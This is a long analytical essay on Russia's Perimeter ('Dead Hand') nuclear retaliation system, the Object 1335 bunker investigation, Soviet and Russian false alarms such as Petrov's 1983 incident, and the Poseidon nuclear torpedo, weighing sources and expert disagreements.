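In the summer of 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, Russia's president from 2008 to 2012, brought up the Dead Hand in a post aimed at President Donald Trump and warned how dangerous it was. Dima recounts that Trump replied on his own social network that he was moving two nuclear submarines to more suitable positions. Medvedev probably knows more about the system than most politicians, since he was president during part of its modernisation. His post shows that a senior Russian politician thought the name useful as a threat, but it was a taunt in a public quarrel and gave no details about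 how the system works.

### The bunker inside Kosvinsky Kamen

In late September 2026 the Sunday Times, the Danish investigative outlet Danwatch and the Dossier Center, a Russian investigative group, published a joint investigation into Object 1335, a command bunker inside Kosvinsky Kamen, a mountain in the northern Urals. The bunker's code name is Grot ("grotto"). Khodorkovsky, a long-standing opponent of Putin, funds the Dossier Center, so it is not a neutral source on the Russian state. Yet Podvig, who rejects the main conclusion that many readers drew from the investigation, considers the Dossier Center's article the most detailed of the three published. He discloses that it quotes him.

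The investigators worked mainly from procurement records. Danwatch's journalists collected more than two million documents from a public database during 2024, according to its report *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026). The Russian authorities repeatedly tried to restrict access, but the journalists got around this with scripts and a network of servers in Russia, Kazakhstan and Belarus. From 2018 the Defence Ministry placed thousands of orders for Object 1335. They included about 22,000 tonnes of steel, 56,500 tonnes of cement, 600 kilometres of electrical cable and 182 ventilation units, according to LB.ua. Per Goltermann, a Danish engineering professor, estimated that the cement would make about 150,000 cubic metres of concrete. Purchases peaked in 2020 and 2021. Satellite images show a new road and large heaps of excavated rock.

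The records contain very little about how the launch system works. They mention at least 24 underground chambers, and main and emergency exits about 2.5 kilometres apart. In 2019 the military bought refrigeration equipment with a total capacity of about 5 megawatts, which the journalists suggest may remove heat from communications and computing equipment that runs all the time. A tender document that Dima describes is more useful. It specifies that Object 1335 would hold command, communications and security equipment, and rooms for staff on permanent standby, so the planners expected people in the bunker around the clock. The records don't show whether those people would make the final decision or only keep the machines running.

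Some experts believe the Defence Ministry published the tenders deliberately so that the West would learn of the work, according to the Czech outlet iDNES.cz's *Objekt 1335. Rusové obnovili bunkr soudného dne*. That would make sense as deterrence, but it fits less well with the attempts to restrict the database or with the rules, reported by Dima, that barred delivery drivers from carrying telephones or computers to the site. Bureaucratic carelessness seems at least as likely an explanation.

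### Revived, or never switched off

Danwatch presented its findings as a sign that the Dead Hand was being reactivated. Jeffrey Lewis, who wrote *The Finger on the Button* with Bruno Tertrais, told its reporters that the Russians were probably putting the system back into operation. He considered this the simplest explanation, though he called it a bold claim. He reasoned that the bunker is known to be the Dead Hand's headquarters, so a huge renovation suggests that it will serve its original purpose. He also said that his contacts inside and outside Russia had confirmed the suspicion. Andy Weber, who oversaw nuclear defence programmes at the Pentagon under President Obama, agreed and pointed to Putin's fear of a decapitating strike. Digi24's *Obiectul 1335 de sub Muntele Apocalipsei*, a long Romanian version of the Danwatch article, gives both men's reasons.

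Tom Røseth of the Norwegian military's staff college told the same reporters that Russia had apparently modernised Perimeter, but he saw the building work mainly as protection. The United States had used bunker-busting bombs against deeply buried sites in Iran, and Russia would have to dig deeper to keep its command post safe. Those strikes came after most of the purchases, so they cannot have prompted the project, though the development of such bombs could have.

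Podvig replied on 30 September that the system could not have been reactivated because it was never deactivated. He accepts that Russia recently completed a major upgrade of the bunker, but he sees nothing to suggest that the upgrade changed the principles of the command system, and he does not take it as a sign of paranoia. Object 1335 is only one of the reserve command posts.

His best evidence is a poster found by the Dossier Center that gives the history of military unit 20003, which operates the bunker. The first entries, for 1975 to 1980, record proposals for a command post with "absolute" protection, meaning it could survive a direct nuclear hit. By 1981 planners had chosen the mountain and found that its rock lets radio waves through unusually well, which suited a bunker with buried antennas. Construction, in the poster's words, "continues to the present day". The following sequence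 comes from the poster and the other Russian publications. The steps for 2005 and 2010 come from the Dossier Center, as cited in *«Мертвая рука» Путина*, a report by the Ukrainian outlet TSN.

| Date | What happened | Who says so |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1981 | Planners propose Grot as a backup for the Rocket Forces' central command post | Unit poster, translated by Podvig |
| 1982 | Construction begins | Unit poster |
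| 2005 | A secret decree orders a new control element for Perimeter | Dossier Center, as TSN reports |
| By 2010 | The new element passes its tests, and the developers hand it over to Grot | Dossier Center, as TSN reports |
| 2018–2024 | Thousands of building orders | Danwatch |
| 2022 | Work is under way to put Perimeter's automation on experimental duty | Retired General Viktor Khalin, in The Insider |
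| 2023 | The object goes on combat duty after years of trial operation | Colonel Y. Andreyev, writing in 2025, in The Insider |

The last two entries are the strongest evidence for a revival, because a system that "goes on combat duty" in 2023 was presumably not on duty before. But Khalin wrote about the automation, and Andreyev about an object that had already been in trial operation for years. Most likely, the new control equipment entered full service in 2023 in a bunker that had never closed, in which case "reactivated" is the wrong word.

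Russian officials said little. Dima reports that the Kremlin did not answer the journalists' questions. On 28 September the history magazine *Rodina*, which belongs to the same publishing family as the government newspaper *Rossiyskaya Gazeta*, ran a neutral summary, *РФ модернизировала советский ядерный контур «Периметр»* (2026). It repeated the investigators' findings about the building work without denying them. The summary calls Perimeter an "automated" system of guaranteed retaliation and omits Khalin's claim about the automatic mode. "Automated" is a milder word than "automatic", but a single word in a history magazine is weak evidence.

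### Khalin's claim

Khalin helped develop the original Perimeter in the 1970s and returned between 2005 and 2010 to lead work on the new control element. In an article in *Veteran Missileman*, a newspaper for former members of the missile forces, he wrote that Russia's leaders now had reliable technical means to retaliate "both in automated and in automatic mode", in Podvig's translation. In 2026 he wrote that Object 1335 had the "technical capability to carry out an automatic retaliatory strike", according to The Insider. LB.ua reports that, by his account, the modernised system also gained mobile command posts and communication links through space.

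Khalin is an engineer who knows the difference between the two modes, and he named both, so he is unlikely to have confused them. He led the work, so he would know what the equipment could do when it passed its tests in 2010. He is a less reliable source on what Russia installed afterwards, because he had already retired when he wrote and the system stayed in trials for years more. He was also writing for old comrades about the achievement of his career. The Russian military may have encouraged him, since a retired general who publishes details of the nuclear command system probably has permission, and it has reasons to want foreign readers to believe in automatic retaliation.

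Even if he is entirely right, he describes what the equipment can do if the leaders choose that mode. TSN notes that the investigation does not claim that the system stands permanently ready to start a nuclear war by itself. The leadership would first have to put it into the right state during an immediate threat of war. Some retellings omit this condition. Focus.ua's *«Мертва рука» Путіна*, for example, reports that the decision to strike can now be made without human participation, but does not mention that people must first switch the mode on.

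Khalin's articles would be a poor substitute for the announcement Belyakov proposed. That announcement was supposed to reach the adversary's government officially during a crisis and leave no doubt that the leaders had switched on the automatic mode. A foreign government reading a line in a veterans' newspaper would learn only that such a mode may exist.

Russia probably has equipment that can launch the command missiles without a final human decision, once its leaders have switched it into that mode. This conclusion relies heavily on one man's account, though Podvig's view that the capability dates back to the 1980s makes it more plausible. There is no public evidence that Russian or Soviet leaders have ever used the mode on duty.

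### What an officer in the bunker adds

Podvig argues that at a reserve command post the difference between the two modes "is not particularly large". He illustrates this by comparing a wire with an officer who turns a key when a red light comes on. If he is right, it matters little whether Khalin's claim is true.

Khodorkovsky takes the opposite view, that the difference is enormous, because a person can hesitate, question the information and check it again. An incident in the 1970s gives him some support. The Rocket Forces' command centre sent out a preliminary command by mistake, and most of the units that received it recognised the error. But it was peacetime, and no instruments were indicating nuclear explosions. Officers in the bunker would have much more reason to believe their orders.

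The case for the officer is much stronger if he refuses to launch more often after a false alarm than after a real attack. Suppose that faults during a crisis satisfied every condition for retaliation. In automatic mode, the command missiles would launch every time. If the officers would turn the key nine times in ten, they would reduce the risk of a mistaken launch by a tenth, and if they would turn it half the time, they would halve it. But officers who are simply reluctant would refuse just as often after a real attack, which weakens the deterrent that Perimeter exists to provide. A planner who cared mainly about deterrence would then have a reason to prefer automatic mode.

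An officer in the bunker might well be able to recognize a false alarm. The sensors measure only what they were designed to measure, and the conditions were written in advance, but a person could notice that ordinary radio stations were still broadcasting or that explosions had registered in only one place. The upgrade may even have improved the officer's chances. If Khalin is right about the mobile command posts and the space links, today's officers have more people they could ask than the 1985 crew had.

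A single missile launched by accident could hit Moscow, cut off the leadership and set off the sensors, which would meet every one of Perimeter's conditions. Yet most people would think a massive retaliation a terrible mistake. Instruments that detect explosions and lost contact cannot by themselves tell such a strike from a full-scale war unless the designers also set a minimum number of explosions. An officer could see the difference without special equipment, but it is not known whether his orders would let him act on it.

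The modes also differ when nobody acts. If the officers in automated mode are confused, disagree or wait, the missiles stay in their silos, whereas in automatic mode waiting leads to a launch. Surviving leaders could not easily call it off, because one condition for the launch is that contact with them has failed, and the same failure would probably block an order to stop. Only somebody at the command post could still intervene, and Khalin does not say in the quoted remarks whether the staff on standby would have a way to do so.

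Soviet planners gave up the original automatic plan because they might not be able to stop it, which suggests they saw a real difference between an officer and an automatic circuit. That plan would have launched if no stop order arrived, whereas the version Podvig has in mind requires confirmation of an attack. Confirmation makes a mistaken launch much less likely, but it does not give anyone a way to stop one that has begun.

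Podvig's argument is stronger for a drilled crew in a real nuclear attack. Hoffman, too, expected such a crew to push the button, and the result would probably be the same as with the machine. The difference between the modes is larger in the situation Belyakov had in mind, where the leaders switch the automatic mode on at the start of a crisis. It might then run for days or weeks, through exercises, power cuts and possibly a conventional war in which communications fail for ordinary reasons. An officer who is free to wait would be most useful during that time. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* states that the supreme commander could issue the preliminary command during a high alert even without a signal from the warning system, so the rules it describes allow the mode to be switched on that early.

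## False alarms and the people who doubted them

As far as outsiders know, no officer in a reserve command post has ever had to decide whether to launch. But Soviet and Russian warning crews and missile units have received false alarms and mistaken orders, and some refused to believe them. Almost no documents about these incidents are public, so *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) relies on semi-official histories, memoirs and interviews. Podvig is fairly confident that the most serious cases are known.

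### The satellite alarm of September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, an alarm went off at Serpukhov-15, a command centre south of Moscow that received data from the Oko early-warning satellites. The computer had registered the launch of an American missile. Within minutes it had registered five, and the warning changed to "missile attack". Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge. The Soviet Union had formally accepted the satellites into service only nine months before.

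Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, worked out a probable cause from the geometry. The satellite on watch, Cosmos 1382, viewed the American missile fields at a shallow angle, which its designers had chosen so that the atmosphere would absorb most of the natural infrared background. When the alarm occurred, the satellite, Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana and the sun were lined up. Clouds normally scatter sunlight, but near the equinox high clouds over the base could have acted as mirrors and reflected it into the sensors, with little air above them to absorb it. This explanation is a guess, as they admit, but it fits the Soviet investigating commission's reported finding that the software had mishandled the signal in difficult lighting.

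The computer automatically passed the alarm to the early-warning army's command centre, and apparently all the way to the General Staff. Petrov's crew then checked the equipment and software and found nothing wrong. They looked at the satellite picture, which did not confirm a launch, and Petrov told the army command centre that the alarm was false. Ryabikhin, however, writes that the engineers removed the visual channel they had planned for operators, so either they did so after 1983 or one of the two accounts is mistaken.

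Petrov had other reasons to doubt the alarm. He thought a surprise attack was unlikely even in that tense year, and that the United States would not start a war with only five missiles. He also knew that the system was new and that false alarms happened.

In the popular version, as in NTI's *The Man Who Saved the World*, Petrov trusted a gut feeling against protocol and may have prevented a nuclear war. Podvig corrects this in a 2022 post on the Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces site. He accepts Petrov's account and considers his call brave and right. But he notes that the decision was not Petrov's to make, because the command centres of the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff were above him. Podvig is certain that somebody there would have recognised the error. Even if nobody had, the leadership could at most have issued the preliminary command, and Soviet forces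 would still have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before retaliating.

Podvig has changed his view of Petrov's role. In his 2000 article, he wrote that Petrov's centre validated warnings before they went further, and mentioned automatic transmission only as a possibility. On that reading, Petrov could have stopped the alarm. By 2022 Podvig was confident that the alarm had gone to Petrov's superiors automatically, which means Petrov was advising them that an alarm they had already received was false.

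Podvig's claim that Petrov's superiors would have caught the error without him is harder to check. In the 2025 paper he calls this "likely", no longer certain. Nothing suggests that the superiors were about to believe the alarm, but they also had Petrov's report. If he had confirmed the attack, they would have had a computer warning endorsed by an experienced officer. Podvig says that nobody knows what would have happened then.

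Petrov believed that the investigators tried to make him a scapegoat. One semi-official history records a "stern conversation" between the defence minister and the system's chief designer, so the designers were blamed too. The following year the Soviet Union apparently began keeping a satellite over the eastern Atlantic to view the American missile fields from a second angle.

### The mistaken alert order of the 1970s

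According to Yarynich's book on nuclear command, a technical fault in the mid-1970s generated an order putting the command centres of the Strategic Rocket Forces on combat alert. The order went to the central command post and to the posts of the missile armies and divisions, about thirty in all. Procedure required them to raise readiness, but only one division did. All the other centres recognised the order as a mistake and ignored the procedure.

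Writers disagree about what kind of order it was. Khodorkovsky calls it a preliminary command, and so does Podvig in his September 2026 post. But in a footnote to his 2025 paper, Podvig explains that Yarynich used the term differently, for an order that raises the alert level of all systems in a crisis. The footnote is more careful and probably right. If so, the fault did not unlock the command system, and no launch order could have passed through even if all thirty centres had obeyed.

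The incident is unusually informative because so many crews received the same wrong order and nearly all doubted it, but Podvig's summary does not explain how they recognised the mistake. Each crew may have judged the order for itself, or a few may have telephoned headquarters and told the others. The order also came in peacetime, when an unexpected alert order looks odd, whereas it would have looked reasonable during the Cuban missile crisis.

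People also caused false alarms. On 13 January 1978 the commander of a radar unit in the Far East, showing a senior party official how the system worked, ran the combat computer in training mode without telling his superiors. The simulated Chinese missile attack reached the General Staff as a real alarm. The early-warning army's command centre cancelled it about seven minutes before the simulated missiles were due to land. In March 1979 the system processed an American missile's path, meant only for calibration, as a real attack. Nobody started the retaliation procedure in response to either alarm.

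### The Norwegian rocket of January 1995

On 25 January 1995 American and Norwegian scientists launched a Black Brant XII research rocket from Andøya, in northern Norway, to study the northern lights. It was much larger than any rocket launched there before, and it climbed to about 1,500 kilometres on a course towards the North Pole. The Russian early-warning radar near Olenegorsk detected it, and the warning system apparently raised an alarm.

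Russian military writers later explained that a single rocket could look threatening because its path resembled that of a Trident missile launched from an American submarine. One such missile, exploded at high altitude, could blind the radars just before a larger attack. Petrov's argument that nobody starts a war with a handful of missiles would therefore have been less reassuring here.

Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the announcement apparently never reached the radar operators. According to one Russian newspaper account, the notice gave the place but not the exact time, which depended on the weather. Officers at the station told *Izvestia* in 1997 that they quickly saw that the rocket was heading towards Spitsbergen and was no danger to Russia.

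Whether the alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin is disputed. The next day he announced that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time and had followed the rocket's path with the defence minister and the generals. Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020) collects Western and Russian accounts of the incident, which differ widely in their judgements. Peter Pry, a former CIA official, called it the most dangerous moment of the missile age. Joseph Cirincione, an American arms control advocate, wrote that he believed Yeltsin's officers had advised a launch. Vladimir Dvorkin, then the head of a Russian Defence Ministry institute, saw no danger. Podvig gave the incident "3 out of 10".

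Podvig finds it plausible that officials staged the briefcase scene for Yeltsin the day after the launch, and cites a message from Blair as evidence. No disinterested source with knowledge of the system has confirmed that the terminals were active on 25 January. Apart from Yeltsin, the main source for the opposing account is Nikolai Sokov, a former Russian diplomat. Sokov wrote in 1997 that the computers had classified the rocket as a combat missile and that the alert had automatically reached the briefcase. But he had left the foreign ministry in 1992, so he did not see this himself.

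The dramatic version also suited several people in Moscow. The war in Chechnya was going badly, and a newspaper report at the time suggested that Yeltsin wanted to remind the West of Russia's nuclear power. The officers who ran the warning system were trying to avoid a takeover by the Strategic Missile Forces and could use the incident to show their importance. Dvorkin had his own interest in reassuring foreigners. Podvig's version seems more likely, though it depends partly on private conversations.

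There is no account of anyone issuing the preliminary command. If Yeltsin did open the briefcase, he could have done nothing more under the standard procedure without that command.

### Which steps people still controlled

In these incidents, computers detected supposed launches, rated their seriousness and sent the alarm upwards, apparently without waiting for an operator's consent. Podvig writes that the satellites' designers were particularly proud that computers did this assessment. In the 1970s a machine even generated an order. But people assessed the alarm at each command centre, argued with one another by telephone, and kept the authority to decide on the preliminary command.

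Human doubt clearly changed what happened in the 1970s, when most of the missile units stayed at normal readiness. In 1978 some people caused an alarm and others cancelled it. In 1983 Petrov's doubt changed the report his superiors received, but it may not have changed anything else. In 1995 operators corrected a classification, but it is unclear how many levels of command had already reacted.

Podvig worries most about automation in this early part of the chain. Officers in a reserve command post have to wait for evidence of explosions, but a warning crew has only an interpretation of sensor data, and an error can look exactly like an attack, as the sunlight over Montana did. If leaders accept the error, they may issue the preliminary command and remove the physical block on a launch order. Podvig notes that the threshold for issuing this command is not especially high, because it launches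 nothing. He doesn't see operators who confirm whatever the screen shows as a safeguard.

This worry is in some tension with his reassuring account of 1983. If Soviet forces would always have waited for explosions, a mistaken preliminary command would have been alarming but would not have led to a launch. The worry makes most sense where the requirement for explosions offers less protection. If Russia has moved to launch on warning, an error in assessment could lead directly to a launch. And if the preliminary command stayed in force during a long war, a single accidental detonation could meet the requirement.

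Two cases that Podvig himself mentions can be cited against his argument, because the operators did not follow the machine. Petrov checked the picture and contradicted the computer, and nearly thirty command centres disregarded an order. People in the loop have been a safeguard at least some of the time.

But the reasons he gives for their doubt do not always hold. Operators knew that the warning system was unreliable, so they suspected a malfunction before an American attack. They also expected a nuclear war to grow out of a long crisis or a conventional war, so an attack on an ordinary night seemed implausible. Better equipment would weaken the first reason, because a crew that has seen few false alarms has less cause to distrust the next alarm. A real crisis would remove the second reason. Podvig considers hostility between Russia and the United States more intense now than at any time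 since the Cuban missile crisis.

The sample is also biased toward operators who overruled a computer, because they make good stories. An operator who wrongly confirmed an alarm that a superior then cancelled may never appear in a memoir. The division that obeyed the mistaken order is on record only because the other divisions did not obey it.

None of this automation depends on modern artificial intelligence. The documented problem is that algorithms from the Soviet period already do much of the assessment. Neither Podvig's 2025 paper nor his September 2026 post documents any Russian plan to use AI in nuclear warning or in advising leaders. That is weak evidence that no plan exists, because neither work surveys Russian military research on AI.

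### Satellites, radars and decision time

The condition of Russia's sensors affects how often operators face a doubtful alarm and what they can check it against. Even the number of satellites in service is disputed. Russia rarely announces when it retires one, so outsiders have to infer it, according to a Swedish defence research report cited in Militarnyi's *Russia’s Space Reconnaissance Capabilities*.

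In a March 2025 post on Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, Podvig concluded that one Tundra satellite, Cosmos-2546, had apparently stopped working the previous autumn. He thought the remaining three could still cover the likely launch areas in the northern hemisphere, but perhaps not reliably. In December he cut his count of working satellites to one, and two satellite trackers gave him reasons to reconsider. Jonathan McDowell pointed out that the high points of four satellites' orbits, including Cosmos-2546's, had hardly moved. Scott Tilley found that all four had begun to drift west together around September 2025, which looks more like a planned manoeuvre than four simultaneous failures. He also picked up radio signals consistent with normal operation.

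Podvig called these arguments "fairly convincing" but still thought the orbits did not look healthy. He expected to know more in a few months. The *Blog archive* of the website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces lists no later post on the satellites, although he published a radar update in August 2026. Four satellites are believed to be enough for continuous coverage, but the site suggests that reliable detection would probably require the full ten.

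Ukrainian attacks have raised doubts about the radars too. After a drone struck the early-warning station at Armavir, in southern Russia, in May 2024, a journalist quoted by Charter 97, a Belarusian opposition news site, claimed that Russia was now "blind" to the south and south-east. The station had covered much of the Mediterranean, where American warships operate. The claim looks exaggerated, or at least out of date, because Podvig's 2026 list shows both Armavir radars as operational. But he judges some stations from old satellite images. His newest Google Earth image of the new radar at Olenegorsk dates from 2021, so his list might miss damage to electronics.

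Reports of destroyed radars often concern equipment other than early-warning stations. The Insider's *Ukrainian military reports strikes on Mi-28 and Mi-17 helicopters in Voronezh Region* (2026) recounts that a Ukrainian brigade said it had destroyed a Nebo-M in Russia in April 2026, about 100 kilometres from the Ukrainian border. The Nebo-M is a mobile radar that can detect aircraft at up to 600 kilometres, and Podvig does not list it among Russia's early-warning stations. Such losses could still matter for nuclear decisions, because the 2024 doctrine allows nuclear use on reliable data about a massive launch of aircraft, cruise missiles or drones. Podvig is unsure whether Russia can detect such an attack.

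Analysts disagree about how much decision time Russia would lose if its satellites failed. Forden and colleagues estimated that radars gave Soviet leaders up to 15 minutes to decide, and that the satellites were meant to extend this to perhaps 30. Podvig now holds that the satellites could confirm an attack but not add decision time. The two views are easier to reconcile if leaders want confirmation from a second type of sensor, because they would then have to wait for the radars anyway. They would gain the extra minutes only by relying on the satellites alone, which gave a false alarm in 1983.

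Without satellites, Russia would lose its earliest alert and one way of checking a radar alarm. Even with satellites, it would have little warning of missiles from nearby submarines. A gap in the radar network could be worse, since satellites would be the only source of warning in that direction and nobody could check their data against another source.

The consequences of a gap in warning coverage depend on how Russia plans to respond to a warning. If it plans to wait for explosions, its leaders need only enough time to issue the preliminary command before the first warhead lands, and a gap would be most dangerous if it hid the attack completely. Russia had no working warning satellites for much of 2015, according to headlines in Podvig's archive, which suggests that it depends on them less than the United States does. If it plans to launch on warning, every lost minute leaves operators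 less time to double-check the warning. Leaders who distrust their sensors might also issue the preliminary command early in a crisis, before any alarm.

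## The Poseidon nuclear torpedo and control after launch

The crews who doubted an alarm did so before any launch. Doubts after a launch usually come too late, because a ballistic missile lands within about half an hour and nobody can recall it. Poseidon, a nuclear-powered, nuclear-capable unmanned torpedo that Russia is developing, would take days to reach its target. People would have time to change their minds if the order turned out to be a mistake or the war ended, but they might have no way to stop the torpedo.

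### What Poseidon is

A submarine would carry Poseidon to sea and release it. A small reactor would then drive it across an ocean, deeper and faster than the submarines that might hunt it, until its warhead exploded at an enemy coast. Russia first called the system Status-6, and NATO calls it Kanyon. Putin said in a 2018 speech that it could carry a conventional or nuclear warhead and attack groups of warships as well as coastal targets.

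Most published figures for Poseidon come from a slide shown on Russian television in 2015, Putin's speeches, or unnamed sources in state media. Outside analysts can only test these figures against photographs, dimensions and physics. The most thorough attempt is *Russia's New Nuclear Weapon Delivery Systems* (2019) by Jill Hruby, a former director of Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. *Poseidon* (Lemmer, 2022), a briefing for the Hertie School in Berlin, collects later estimates. *Poseidon Intercontinental Nuclear Autonomous Torpedo demystified*, by the submarine analyst H. I. Sutton, reviews the popular claims and rejects several. *Russia's Status-6 Nuclear Submarine Drone (Poseidon)*, from the Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM), compares the project with its Soviet predecessors.

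| | Russian officials and media | Outside estimates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length | 24 m (2015 slide) | 20 to 24 m, from video images (Hruby) |
| Range | 10,000 km (2015 slide) | Practically unlimited (Lemmer) |
| Top speed | 185 km/h (2015 slide); 110 to 130 km/h (media, 2018); up to 200 km/h (media, 2025) | About 130 km/h is more plausible than 185 (Sutton) |
| Depth | 1,000 m (2015 slide) | The most credible of the original claims (Hruby) |
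| Reactor | 100 times smaller than a submarine's (Putin) | Cooled by gas or by liquid metal; both are guesses (Hruby) |
| Warhead | Up to 100 megatons (media, 2015); 2 megatons (state media, 2018) | About 2 megatons (Hruby, Lemmer); at most a few (PISM) |

Newsday (2025) cited Russian media for a speed of 200 km/h, well above what Sutton finds plausible. He also rejects reports that the vehicle cuts drag by travelling inside a bubble of gas, because its shape and propulsion are wrong for that. Putin called the vehicle quiet, but Hruby thinks it would probably be loud enough to detect on a long, fast run. She also thinks the United States would struggle to destroy it even after detecting it, because of its speed and depth.

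### How large the warhead is

The slide gives the best physical evidence about the warhead. It shows a cylindrical space 1.5 metres wide and 4 metres long. The Tsar Bomba, a 50-megaton Soviet device and the most powerful bomb ever exploded, was 2.1 metres wide and 8 metres long. Hruby concludes that a yield of 2 megatons is more likely than 50 or 100.

The comparison is stronger evidence against a yield of 100 megatons than for a yield of 2. The space on the slide has about a quarter of the Tsar Bomba's volume, so a warhead with the same yield per cubic metre would yield roughly 13 megatons. The 2-megaton figure comes from an unnamed source quoted by the state news agency TASS in May 2018, and outside analysts had read that figure before they made their estimates. Their agreement with it is therefore weaker confirmation than it appears in the table.

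In October 2025, Putin said that the power of Poseidon's warhead was "significantly higher" than that of Sarmat, Russia's new heavy intercontinental missile, according to ClickOrlando's *Putin says Russia's nuclear-armed underwater drone was tested successfully* (2025). Hruby puts Sarmat's total yield at 8 megatons, probably divided among 10 to 16 warheads. If Putin meant the total, Poseidon's yield would exceed 8 megatons and the usual estimate of 2 megatons would be wrong. If he was comparing single warheads, the usual estimate fits his claim, because each Sarmat warhead would yield only 0.5 to 0.8 megatons. The second reading fits the other evidence better, though he may have been boasting.

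Nobody has traced the 100-megaton figure to a reliable source. Journalists may have borrowed it from the physicist Andrei Sakharov, who in 1961 proposed a nuclear-powered torpedo with a 100-megaton warhead. In 2015 Russian media added the claim that the warhead had a cobalt casing, meant to leave a coast radioactive for years. Sutton found that those reports relied on a description by Leo Szilard, a physicist who died in 1964. According to PISM, Cold War research showed that large-scale contamination would take many warheads and a huge amount of cobalt.

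The claim that Poseidon could cause a radioactive tsunami is also poorly founded. A 1996 report for the American Defense Nuclear Agency found that an explosion in shallow water puts only about 5 per cent of its energy into waves. Reuters' *Putin says Russia tested Poseidon nuclear-capable super torpedo* (2025) still describes Poseidon as a weapon that could trigger radioactive ocean swells.

Even with these corrections, Poseidon is a large weapon. Two megatons is about 133 times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, and an underwater explosion in a harbour would produce heavy local fallout, which an air burst would largely avoid. Poseidon may also contaminate its surroundings before anyone uses it. Its small reactor probably has little shielding, and the head of Norwegian intelligence told CNN in 2021 that radiological accidents had already happened.

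### The programme and its submarines

The Soviet navy twice rejected this kind of weapon. In 1954 it rejected the T-15, a 40-tonne battery-powered torpedo with a range of 30 kilometres and a nuclear warhead for use against naval bases. It later rejected Sakharov's version. By then it had submarines with ballistic missiles, and missiles would have destroyed the same bases in the first exchange of a war.

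Sutton dates the present project to about 2000 and considers the test submarine Sarov the clearest early sign of it. The Sarov, which Russia launched in 2007, has a forward-facing hangar about 24 metres long. Russia built the Sarov when it had little money for submarines, and Sutton can think of no reason for such a hangar except to test a very large torpedo. Hruby describes satellite images that show crews loading dummy weapons onto the submarine as early as 2012.

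The public learned of the project in September 2015, when an American news site, the Washington Free Beacon, reported on it. In November, Russian television showed Putin meeting his commanders with a slide about the weapon visible. The Kremlin called this an accident, but some analysts thought Russia had staged it. A few suspected that the weapon did not exist or was cover for something else. Their view became harder to believe in February 2018, when the Pentagon listed the system among Russia's nuclear delivery vehicles. Putin presented it himself the following month.

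In February 2019 Putin said that underwater tests of Poseidon had succeeded, according to the defence publisher Janes. In January 2023 TASS reported that the submarine Belgorod had released mock-ups of the torpedo. Days later it reported that a first batch of the weapons was ready. According to Lemmer, American intelligence counted at least 11 trials by 2019 and expected Poseidon to enter service in 2027.

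The most ambitious test, if it happened as Putin described, took place on 28 October 2025. He announced it the next day at a Moscow hospital. TASS's summary of his remarks, *Poseidon, media access to trapped Kiev forces, soldiers' heroism*, quotes him as saying that Russia had for the first time launched Poseidon from a submarine with its booster motor and then switched on the reactor, which drove it "for a certain period of time". This implies that no earlier launch at sea had used the reactor, although Russian media had reported reactor tests since 2018.

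Putin named no place, distance or duration for the test. The War Zone's *Powered Test Of Poseidon Nuclear Torpedo, Putin Claims* (2025) found no independent verification and few of the ship and aircraft movements that such a test would normally bring, though one observer spotted six unidentified ships off the eastern coast of Novaya Zemlya that day, far from civilian routes. Even if Putin's account is accurate, running the reactor for an unstated time does not show that it can power the torpedo across an ocean. His spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, spoke of combat duty as still to come, according to TASS's *Poseidon vehicle tests, Eurasia's security*.

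The evidence for the submarines is much better, because satellites can photograph them. The Belgorod, 184 metres long, entered service in 2022. Most analysts think it can carry six Poseidons, but The Insider's *Russian submarine capable of carrying Poseidon "nuclear super torpedo" goes to sea* (2026) reports four launch tubes. The Belgorod also carries a deep-diving submarine for secret work on the seabed, so it would probably not be on standby to fire Poseidons all the time.

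The Khabarovsk is the first submarine that Russia designed from the start to carry Poseidon. The Sevmash shipyard on the White Sea laid it down in July 2014, planned to deliver it in 2020, and launched it on 1 November 2025. *Russia launches submarine Khabarovsk made for robotic systems* (Barton and Plunkett, 2025) reported that the Defence Ministry's announcement mentioned only "robotic systems of various types". Sutton had argued years earlier that the submarine made sense only as a Poseidon carrier.

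In August 2026 Russian military blogs reported that the Khabarovsk had gone to sea on the 16th. The Barents Observer's *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time* noted that neither the shipyard nor state media had published anything about the voyage. The submarine is due to join the Pacific Fleet, possibly next year. The Insider calls it the only submarine of its project, while The Barents Observer counts it as the first of three, the second being the Orenburg. They may be counting differently, since Sutton expected the later boats to have a new project number.

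Russia has one submarine in service that can carry Poseidon and another in trials, but The Insider notes that there is no confirmation that the weapon itself is finished.

### What "autonomous" means here

Nothing published about Poseidon supports the idea that it would decide for itself whether to attack, though the terms used for it can suggest this. The 2015 slide called Status-6 an "autonomous underwater vehicle", and news reports often call it a drone. In *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green found no evidence that it would choose its own targets.

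Russia has not published Poseidon's launch procedure. If it resembles the procedure for the navy's other nuclear weapons, a crew would release the torpedo on an order from higher command, and under the 2024 doctrine the president would decide whether to use it. People would also have chosen the target, either before the submarine sailed or when the order came.

After launch, Poseidon would have to steer, avoid obstacles and possibly evade pursuers on its own, because seawater absorbs radio waves. Very low frequencies can reach a submarine a few tens of metres down, but they carry only short messages, and slowly. At 1,000 metres no radio signal gets through. Sound travels much further under water, but a vehicle that transmits sound gives away its position. Operating without outside control does not require artificial intelligence in the modern sense. Ordinary torpedoes and cruise missiles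 have followed stored courses for decades.

Lemmer outlines two weapons that would fit the public description of Poseidon. One is a torpedo that runs straight to a city programmed before launch, with no further contact. The other is a vehicle that could roam the oceans for months, in regular contact with Russian commanders, until someone ordered it to attack. The second would give people far more control, because they would decide whether to attack after the launch, but it would also keep a nuclear warhead at sea for months on an uncrewed vehicle.

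Sutton gives several reasons to think that Poseidon is a torpedo rather than a roaming vehicle. A roaming vehicle with unlimited range could be launched from a pier, so it would not need a huge submarine to carry it. It would not need Poseidon's speed or depth either. It would need a buoyancy system and thrusters for moving slowly, and the leaked 2015 drawing seems to show no buoyancy system. His argument is persuasive for the version in the drawing, but Russia may now be testing a different design.

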